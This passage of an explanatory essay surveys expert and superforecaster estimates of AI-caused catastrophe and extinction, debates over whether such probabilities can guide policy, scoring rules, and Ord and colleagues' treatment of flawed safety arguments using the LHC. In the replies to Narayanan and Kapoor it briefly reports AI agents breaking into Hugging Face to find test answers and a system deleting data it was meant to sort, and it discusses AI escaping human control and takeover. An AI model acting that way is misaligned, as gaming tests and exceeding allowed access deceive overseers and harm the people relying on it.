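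The tournament used the same threshold for a global catastrophe as the LEAP panel. The researcher Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 12% probability to an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. If extinction counts as one kind of catastrophe, at least three quarters of the catastrophe risk in both groups' forecasts comes from events that leave survivors.

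The superforecasters put the chance of nuclear weapons causing a catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, higher than their estimate for AI. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share, so their low estimates did not lead them to dismiss the danger.

These forecasts are now dated, because participants last changed them on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of tournament discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

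In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. Eleven participants were "concerned" domain experts, whom the organisers found through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. The other eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

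The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers counted only extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A worldwide dictatorship with a working economy would not have counted, however long it lasted. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

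The concerned group and the sceptics both put about a 90% probability on AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and some of them thought that killing every last person would stay difficult even for an advanced AI. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

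The organisers then asked about a wider set of outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years: extinction, a major fall in population, or very low self-reported well-being. The medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. This question covered milder outcomes and also allowed more than nine extra centuries for them to happen, so the medians don't establish that the two sides agree about everything except extinction, though people often quote them as evidence of this. For example, a sceptic who expects AI to take over in 2450 can give a high probability and still think the present century is safe.

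### What the LEAP panel expects

The LEAP panel of 2026 offers better evidence, because it is larger and its organisers did not choose people because they disagreed about AI risk. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. At its start, the panel also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the organisers weight to match the US population.

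In the ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a major harm event by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Both expert groups also estimated that, if such an event happens at all, there is an even chance it happens by 2035 and a one-in-four chance it happens by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives a probability of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031, though medians do not multiply exactly. Panellists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems, and less often transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The typical event they expected is closer to a blackout than to the engineered plagues and rebellious machines discussed in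 much public argument.

The public thought a deadly AI event less likely than experts and superforecasters did, but also tended to expect less good from AI overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's previous survey, in which 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 70% of superforecasters. One possible explanation for both differences is that experts and superforecasters expect AI to be more powerful, which raises the chance of both harm and benefit.

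For a global catastrophe, the organisers asked about two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of an AI-caused global catastrophe:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
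| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Neither column is a forecast of what will happen, because each assumes an answer to how fast AI will improve. To get an overall figure, a reader has to supply the probability of each future. If she thought there was a 25% chance of rapid progress and a 75% chance of slow progress, with nothing in between, her probability of a catastrophe by 2100 would be

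$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 2\% = 4\%$$

If she thought rapid progress was 75% likely, it would be 8%. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore come from different views of how fast AI will progress. The optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They differed over whether a disaster would ever grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and prompt governments to act.

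The median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated what share of the total catastrophic risk each respondent attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about two thirds if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Respondents who gave AI a smaller share considered nuclear war or natural pandemics substantial dangers in their own right. Those who gave it a larger share doubted that any catastrophe would be free of AI's influence, so the two groups disagreed partly about what counts as "AI-related".

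The panel also forecast harms that need not kill anyone. The median expert expected about two of the ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, the same as now. But if AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% probability to four or more, which would require at least two of today's eight largest democracies to become authoritarian, and 5% to five or more. On cybercrime, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. With rapid progress, experts gave a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. That is close to the $100 billion threshold for a major harm event, but the losses would come from many separate crimes.

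Rapid AI progress carries larger benefits as well as higher risk. In the panel's tenth survey, conducted in June and July 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many of the forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be the main reason for fewer deaths in the near term, since poverty and weak health systems keep these diseases deadly.

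### Forecasts of deaths in the thousands and millions

Between 50 deaths and 800 million there is a large gap, and three other groups have made forecasts that fall inside it.

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists gave similar answers. Over ten years, an annual risk of 0.3% amounts to about 3%, and an annual risk of 1.5% to about 14%.

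Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The experts' estimate may not now be 1.5%, because people do not always revise their forecasts in the way they said they would. Before they saw the Active Site results, Parry and colleagues' respondents still gave a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 a median probability of only 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that anyone was inconsistent. People may also have taken the test less seriously as a sign of danger once a model had passed it and no epidemic had followed.

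The experts in the 2025 survey also thought precautions would remove most of the added risk. Their median forecast rose to 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against misuse and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national-security practitioners in the US government between 30 April and 15 July 2026. They asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. While 26% of respondents chose a probability of 10% or more, most chose lower figures, typically from 1% to just under 5%. A majority put the probability of extinction within 50 years below 1%.

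These answers are close to those of the LEAP experts, who gave a 1% or 5% chance by 2050 to a catastrophe eighty times as large. Disasters of the smaller size have been far more common, so one would expect the practitioners' probabilities to be much higher. The practitioners may simply be less worried than the LEAP experts, or people asked about an "AI catastrophe" may imagine much the same event whatever death toll the question specifies.

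Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. They emphasise that 61% of those who gave both a risk estimate and a limit put the risk at or above their limit. However, only 56 people gave both, and the 61% includes 16% whose estimate and limit fell in the same range. The other 45%, about 25 people, put the risk in a higher range than their limit. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, so people interested in AI policy may be overrepresented.

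The highest numbers come from Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025 they ran a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and answer again. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, and its 272 participants rated only those they had expertise in. The experts estimated that if governments and companies added no new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks would each have at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophic outcome by late 2030. The probability was 21% for the misuse of AI in weapons and cyberattacks and 12.8% for false information. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%, but every risk still had at least a 5% probability.

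These figures are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The LEAP experts implied a probability of about 16% by 2031 for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from any AI cause. The Delphi experts gave a higher probability to a single kind of risk, although their threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion. Three features of the Delphi study probably explain much of the difference. First, experts could count a harm as catastrophic because of "civilizational-scale" damage to things like privacy or democratic norms, even if nobody died. Second, they were rating the total harm from a kind of risk over five years, which can reach the threshold more easily than a single event can. Third, Saeri and colleagues reported means instead of medians. If five experts answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 60%, the median is 2% but the mean is almost 14%.

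Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their severity scale could move a risk across the 10% threshold, and that their results do not give the probability of at least one catastrophe. Experts see a 21% chance of catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks by 2030, but this is not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths.

### Why people disagree most about extinction

The table compares the median answers of the groups that disagreed. The last column divides the higher probability by the lower one.

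| Question | Lower median | Higher median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (2023 collaboration) | 0.12% (sceptics) | 20% (concerned) | 167 |
| Extinction by 2100 (XPT) | 0.38% (superforecasters) | 3% (AI experts) | 8 |
| Global catastrophe by 2100 (XPT) | 2.1% (superforecasters) | 12% (AI experts) | 6 |
| Severe outcomes within 1,000 years (2023 collaboration) | 30% (sceptics) | 40% (concerned) | 1.3 |
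| Major harm event by 2050 (LEAP) | 62% (experts) | 70% (superforecasters) | 1.1 |

Experts and superforecasters disagree very widely about the likelihood of extinction but only slightly about the smallest harms. In the last row, the superforecasters are more worried than the experts, which reverses the usual order.

The pattern is less clear than the table suggests. The ratio between two forecasts has to shrink as the probabilities rise, because neither can exceed 100%. Measured in percentage points, the XPT groups were further apart on catastrophe (about 10 points) than on extinction (under 3). The XPT is also the only study here in which the same people answered both questions with the same deadline, and its ratio fell only from 8 to 6. The largest drop, from 167 to 1.3, comes from a project that chose its participants because they disagreed about existential catastrophe, so they were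 bound to be further apart on that question than on most others.

Still, there is a good reason to expect something like this pattern. Extinction takes more steps than a deadly accident, and disagreements multiply along with the steps. Suppose one forecaster gives each step of a scenario an 80% chance, and another gives it 40%. For a harm that needs only one step, they differ by a factor of two. For one that needs seven, their answers are

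$$0.8^7 \approx 21\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4^7 \approx 0.16\%$$

and they differ by a factor of 128. Two people with moderately different views about each stage can therefore end up about as far apart as the groups in the 2023 project.

The concerned participants would probably object to this way of setting up the problem. They summarized their position by saying that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely. On that view, survival depends on a long chain of steps, and multiplying their probabilities makes it improbable. So the two sides may disagree about which outcome to expect by default, as well as about the probability of each step. This hardly matters for a harm event with 50 deaths, since neither side thinks much would have to happen to cause one.

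Forecasts also diverge when the question is unclear. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which could happen without hurting anybody. The median was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Someone who thinks of an agent breaking into a company's servers for a few days would give a higher number than someone who thinks of a permanent takeover.

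### Wording, anchoring and selection

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists question framing, anchoring and selection as weaknesses of expert surveys. All three could cause surveys to misrepresent disagreement about extinction.

When the XPT's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds instead and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to less than one in ten million. Few people would write 0.00001% unprompted, so asking for percentages pushes estimates of tiny probabilities upwards. This can't have much effect on estimates for an event that people think is about as likely as not. Some of the extra disagreement about extinction may therefore reflect how people express very small probabilities. Even among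 the XPT's superforecasters, the highest estimate of AI extinction risk was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero one.

Specialists are less easily swayed than the public, but wording affects them too. A survey in late 2023 asked 2,778 AI researchers about outcomes as bad as human extinction. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

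*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The XPT's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the danger, four of which were 5%. The experts' final median for extinction was 3%. One participant, whose own figure was 22%, suspected that others had been reluctant to go above a well-known estimate of 10% because they saw it as the highest respectable answer. The superforecasters saw the same material but gave much lower estimates, so anchoring could explain why the experts' answers clustered but not why the two groups differed.

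Selection is a better explanation of that gap, because people who already fear a danger are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. At a 2026 gathering of people who work on existential risk, the median estimate among 59 attendees was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Among the volunteers who entered a contest to predict AI progress in 2025, three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But in another survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as the one thing about AI that most worried them.

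Selection can bias the low estimates as well. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where the forecast that things will stay as they are is usually right. A habit of predicting no change would lead them to underestimate a danger that depends on an abrupt one.

LEAP addresses these problems by questioning the same people repeatedly, so a change in the median reflects people changing their minds rather than a change in who was asked. In April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question they had first answered in 2025, about how important a technology AI would be by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, which brought the two groups closer together. The XPT's experts gave AI catastrophe a 12% probability by 2100 and LEAP's experts give it 2% or 10%, but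 these are different people, so the lower figures do not show that experts have become less worried.

Neither group has yet proved more reliable than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts on the 38 XPT questions that had known answers by then. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to this happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants who did well were about as worried about the year 2100 as those who did badly.

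## Whether a probability can be put on an event without precedent

Forecasters' track records in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did not show whose long-range forecasts to believe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on any forecast of human extinction from AI, because nobody has a sound way to produce or check one.

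They object to basing public policy on these forecasts, not to academics making them or companies using them privately. A government that restricts what people may do because of a probability has to be able to explain where the number came from, whereas someone offering odds on a horse race does not. If it banned the open release of AI models, for example, it would be asking the people and companies who benefit from open models to make a sacrifice.

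### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer can estimate a driver's risk of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers. The choice of drivers to count might change the estimate by 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate. The odds of political events are harder to estimate. In 2015, someone estimating the odds of Greece leaving the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far less like any past event than a Greek exit was. Forecasters have tried to estimate its probability from animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor say we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

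A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid strike end a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use data from nuclear tests and some physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. These methods work because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The unknowns about AI are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and no comparable theory exists for either.

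That leaves personal judgement. In the XPT, the probability of extinction given by an AI expert at the upper quartile was at least 100 times that given by a superforecaster at the lower quartile. Few of the forecasters' written reasons involved quantitative models. One reason was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's.

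Even when estimates disagree widely, one of them could be about right, but an official can't tell which one.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster who can't explain her number might still point to a good record. Researchers usually measure that record with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(o_i - p_i)^2$$

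Here $p_i$ is the probability she gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The *logarithmic score* is instead $-\ln p$ if the event happens and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. Both are *proper scoring rules*, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) defines as rules that give a forecaster an incentive to report what she believes.

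| Forecast | Brier penalty if it doesn't happen | Brier penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't happen | Log penalty if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| One in a million | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Suppose the true chance of an event is one in a million and a forecaster says 1%. Her estimate is 10,000 times too high, but her penalty under the Brier score will almost certainly be only 0.0001. If she says 50% on a single ordinary question, her penalty is 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large.

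Narayanan and Kapoor turn this into a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions about different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. They conclude that for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score, each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score.

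Rough arithmetic shows why the numbers are so large. G goes wrong on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. If his minimum is $\epsilon$, his average penalty exceeds F's by about $\epsilon^2/4$ under the logarithmic score and $\epsilon^3/3$ under the Brier score. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, these gaps are 0.000025 and 0.00000033. Meanwhile luck moves individual scores up and down, with a variance of about 0.1. Over $N$ forecasts, the typical effect of luck on the average is $\sqrt{0.1/N}$. For that to shrink to the size of a gap $d$, $N$ has to be at least about $0.1/d^2$:

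$$\frac{0.1}{(2.5 \times 10^{-5})^2} \approx 1.6 \times 10^8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.1}{(3.3 \times 10^{-7})^2} \approx 9 \times 10^{11}$$

The result depends heavily on giving F and G different questions. If both answer the same ones, any surprise affects both, so most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough under either score. Around 1,000 of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. About five of these events would happen, whereas G's forecasts would imply ten. A test made up only of such rare events could therefore reveal G's error with about 1,000 questions.

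So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of overestimate empirically undetectable. But a thousand rare-event questions is a lot, and only 38 of the XPT's questions had known answers by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did no better on those 38 than a simple rule of assuming nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also acknowledged in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that most of the evidence on how to forecast well comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%.

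Forecasts of how many people a disaster will kill have a similar limit. A forecaster can give a distribution that assigns a probability to every possible death toll. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) reports a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, there is always another distribution with almost the same expected score but a different tail. Two forecasters could thus have nearly identical records and still disagree about the largest disasters, which account for most of the expected deaths.

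Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates up. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who says zero and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so they think someone unsure of the true chance will report the high end of her range. This objection is weaker. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Under a proper scoring rule, she expects the best score if she reports the average, about 0.5%. That is half the high figure but 5,000 times the low one. It still isn't an exaggeration, because an even chance of a 1% risk is a 0.5% risk.

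### Smaller harms are easier to estimate and check

The 2024 essay is mainly about extinction, and its objections are weaker for smaller harms. Past epidemics, blackouts and cyberattacks are imperfect guides to ones involving AI, but they are much better guides than the dodo's extinction is to human extinction. Marani and colleagues fitted a curve to 395 epidemics, which is roughly what astronomers do with asteroids, although with fewer cases and less physics to help choose the right curve.

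In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that history offers many precedents for the social and political damage they fear, such as the harsh working conditions and inequality of the Industrial Revolution. But they also write that AI risk probabilities in general "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". The argument about extinction doesn't support a claim that broad. Righetti's estimate of the risk from bioterrorism is very imprecise, but he took some of its inputs from data. A critic can also find an input she rejects, replace it and see how the estimate changes. This partly provides the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

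Forecasters also disagree less about smaller harms, but this is at best weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that forecasters may share the same biases, in which case they could agree and all be wrong.

The bigger advantage is that the estimates can be checked against what happens. A forecaster might put the chance of an AI failure killing ten hospital patients at 1% a year in each of 30 countries. After ten years she has made 300 forecasts and should have seen about three such failures. If there have been none, her estimate is probably too high, since the chance of seeing none would be only $0.99^{300} \approx 5\%$ if it were right. This assumes that the countries' failures are independent, which they wouldn't be if the hospitals all used the same software, but she would still learn something within a decade. Nobody can test estimates for extinction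 or a permanent worldwide dictatorship in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI's test scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on such questions. They warn that a question's wording matters a great deal. When they wrote, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams, which they consider weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

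### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that human extinction caused by AI does have precedents. He divides it into three parts: people build an AI more capable than they are, it does not share their goals, and it drives them to extinction. For the first, AI had already beaten people at chess and Go. For the second, one system that was supposed to sort data had deleted it instead, and companies often fail to serve the interests of the people they answer to. For the third, other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate since humans came to dominate the planet. Tokson says an estimator can use such cases to give each part a probability and then multiply the three.

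Tokson's precedents for the first two parts are much better now than when he wrote. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for test answers. The precedents for the third part have not improved in the same way. Humans wiped out the dodo, but rats have flourished alongside us, and it isn't obvious which of them humanity would resemble if AI were more capable than us. Multiplying the probabilities of the parts also compounds any disagreement about them, as in any scenario with several steps. Tokson has shown that people can reason about the parts, but not that they will arrive at similar numbers.

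He also relies on a survey in which, he says, most AI experts gave extinction or something equally bad a chance of at least 10%. If he means the survey of 2,778 researchers from late 2023, that was true for only one wording of the question.

Another reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have one in mind. Karger told 80,000 Hours that congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume the risk is large enough to matter, and that publishing a forecast at least lets people say where they disagree with it. Hickman (2024), who worked for Metaculus, applies this argument in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Hickman points out that this is also a forecast, and asks how large the increase would be.

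She gives an example of how numbers help. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. He sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and says he would raise his estimate of the extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already a risk of one in 100,000, ten times his stated total. The mistake supports her case in a way she may not have intended, since nobody could have caught it if he had only called the risk "remote" and the attack "worrying".

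Consistent numbers can still be badly wrong, and readers may not know how to interpret them. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate was about a thousandth of that.

Financial markets are a more practical model for using subjective estimates. Analysts can't measure a particular company's chance of bankruptcy by watching it fail many times, but investors still estimate that chance, and their estimates affect its share price. Lenders and managers then act on the price without needing a theory of bankruptcy. However, investors who judge badly lose money, usually within a few years, and their judgement can be tested on thousands of companies. Estimates of extinction can't be tested this way, because nobody could collect on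 a bet that humanity would die out. A bet on a cyberattack costing $10 billion could be collected, so markets and insurers could test estimates of some smaller harms.

### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Doubts about probability estimates apply to low ones as well as high ones. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion, they do so on the assumption that their argument is sound, which it might not be.

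Let $X$ mean that the catastrophe happens and $A$ that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument is either sound or unsound, so the two cases add up to the whole probability:

$$P(X) = P(X \text{ and } A) + P(X \text{ and not } A)$$

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this to each term gives

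$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Now suppose the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, with another chance of one in a thousand. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be that the experts had made a mistake, not that a one-in-a-billion event had occurred.

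A flaw rate of one in a thousand is, if anything, generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. That is a crude guide to safety reports in physics, which may get more checking than an average paper, but many flawed papers are also never retracted. Ord and colleagues identify three places where an argument can fail:

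- *The theory.* Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not know about radioactivity, which produces heat inside the planet.
- *The model.* In 1954, American weapons designers expected a nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. They had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the yield was 15.
- *The calculation.* NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

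Their own argument could also be mistaken. But even if there were a 90% chance that the experts' figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, the overall estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times higher.

### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on a real dispute over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine at the physics laboratory CERN that smashes protons together at higher energies than any earlier machine. Critics feared that it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth.

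*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the legal scholar Johnson (2017), traces how the reassurances about colliders changed. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC might, if space had extra dimensions. CERN responded in a 2003 report that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed. In 2004 a prominent scientist questioned that theory, and CERN commissioned more work.

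*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) summarises the resulting case for safety, which was much stronger. Cosmic rays with more energy than the LHC's protons have struck the Earth often enough to equal about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the planet has survived. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If such black holes could grow quickly, they would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

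Several separate arguments are better than one long one, because the others can still hold if one is flawed. If three independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that all three are unsound is one in a million. But arguments produced by the same community of physicists can't be expected to be fully independent. Four of the five members of the safety group, including Ellis, worked in CERN's theory division.

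Ellis and colleagues concluded that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Ord and colleagues thought this confidence was unjustified. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to stay below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no substantive argument for a figure that low.

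Even if the safety case contained a mistake, disaster would still require that extra dimensions exist, and that the black holes survive and grow fast without having already destroyed any stars. Someone could reasonably put the chance of disaster after a mistake at one in a million, which would make the total one in ten billion. The formula doesn't show whether that is more sensible than 0.15%.

A machine can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed, as the case of the RHIC, an older collider on Long Island, shows. Its safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, said that theory alone was enough to "exclude any safety problem at RHIC confidently", and then added evidence from cosmic rays. A related study put the risk below two in a billion per year. After the RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the reasoning ignored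 a selection effect, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected upper limit was less than one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed a real flaw in a high-stakes argument, as Ord and colleagues would expect, but finding it gave nobody a reason to shut the collider down.

CERN switched the LHC off in June 2026 to prepare a successor for 2030, nearly 17 years after its first proton collisions. The Earth's survival through those years adds very little to the evidence that such collisions are safe, and the best evidence is still the survival of old stars. Nobody would have been left to record the result if the collisions had destroyed the Earth, and a record of that length rules out, at the 95% level, only a risk above about 18% a year.

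### What the formula does to estimates about AI

Unlike cosmic ray collisions, AI has no natural counterpart that has been occurring for billions of years, so extreme confidence is harder to justify. Suppose a sceptic has an argument that puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI this century at one in a million. For that to be her overall estimate, she must be almost certain that the argument is right, or almost certain that no catastrophe would happen even if it were wrong. Experts and superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, so a 10% chance that she has missed something important seems modest.

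The number that should replace hers depends on how large the risk would be if her argument fails. If it would be 1%, the total is about 0.1%. If it would be one in 10,000, the total is about one in 100,000. The formula shows that one in a million is hard to defend, but it doesn't establish which of the other two totals is right. It also doesn't support a 10% chance of catastrophe.

It also lowers estimates that are extremely high. Someone whose argument implies a 95% chance of catastrophe, but who admits a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and a 5% risk if it is, should believe in a 68% chance:

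$$0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.68$$

A small chance that the argument behind a moderate estimate is flawed changes the estimate little. A one-in-a-thousand chance of error can't move a 5% estimate by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. But if the argument is as likely to be wrong as right, the final estimate is the average of 5% and the probability one would assign without the argument.

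Narayanan and Kapoor distrust guessed probabilities, and their objection is fair here, because no model can calculate the probability that it is itself wrong. Any number added to allow for a flawed argument is therefore a guess. But leaving that number out amounts to setting the chance of a flaw at zero, which is a worse guess.

Ord and colleagues suggest a way to reduce some of the guesswork: ask what an argument about a huge disaster implies for smaller, more common ones, and compare that with the record. Righetti's model gives a 0.8% yearly chance that a lone attacker or small group would release a home-made virus without help from AI. At that rate, the chance of no such attack in the 50 years to 2019 would have been 67%, so a record without one fits his model well. It would also fit a rate a hundred times lower, but a rate above about 6% a year would be hard to reconcile with that record.

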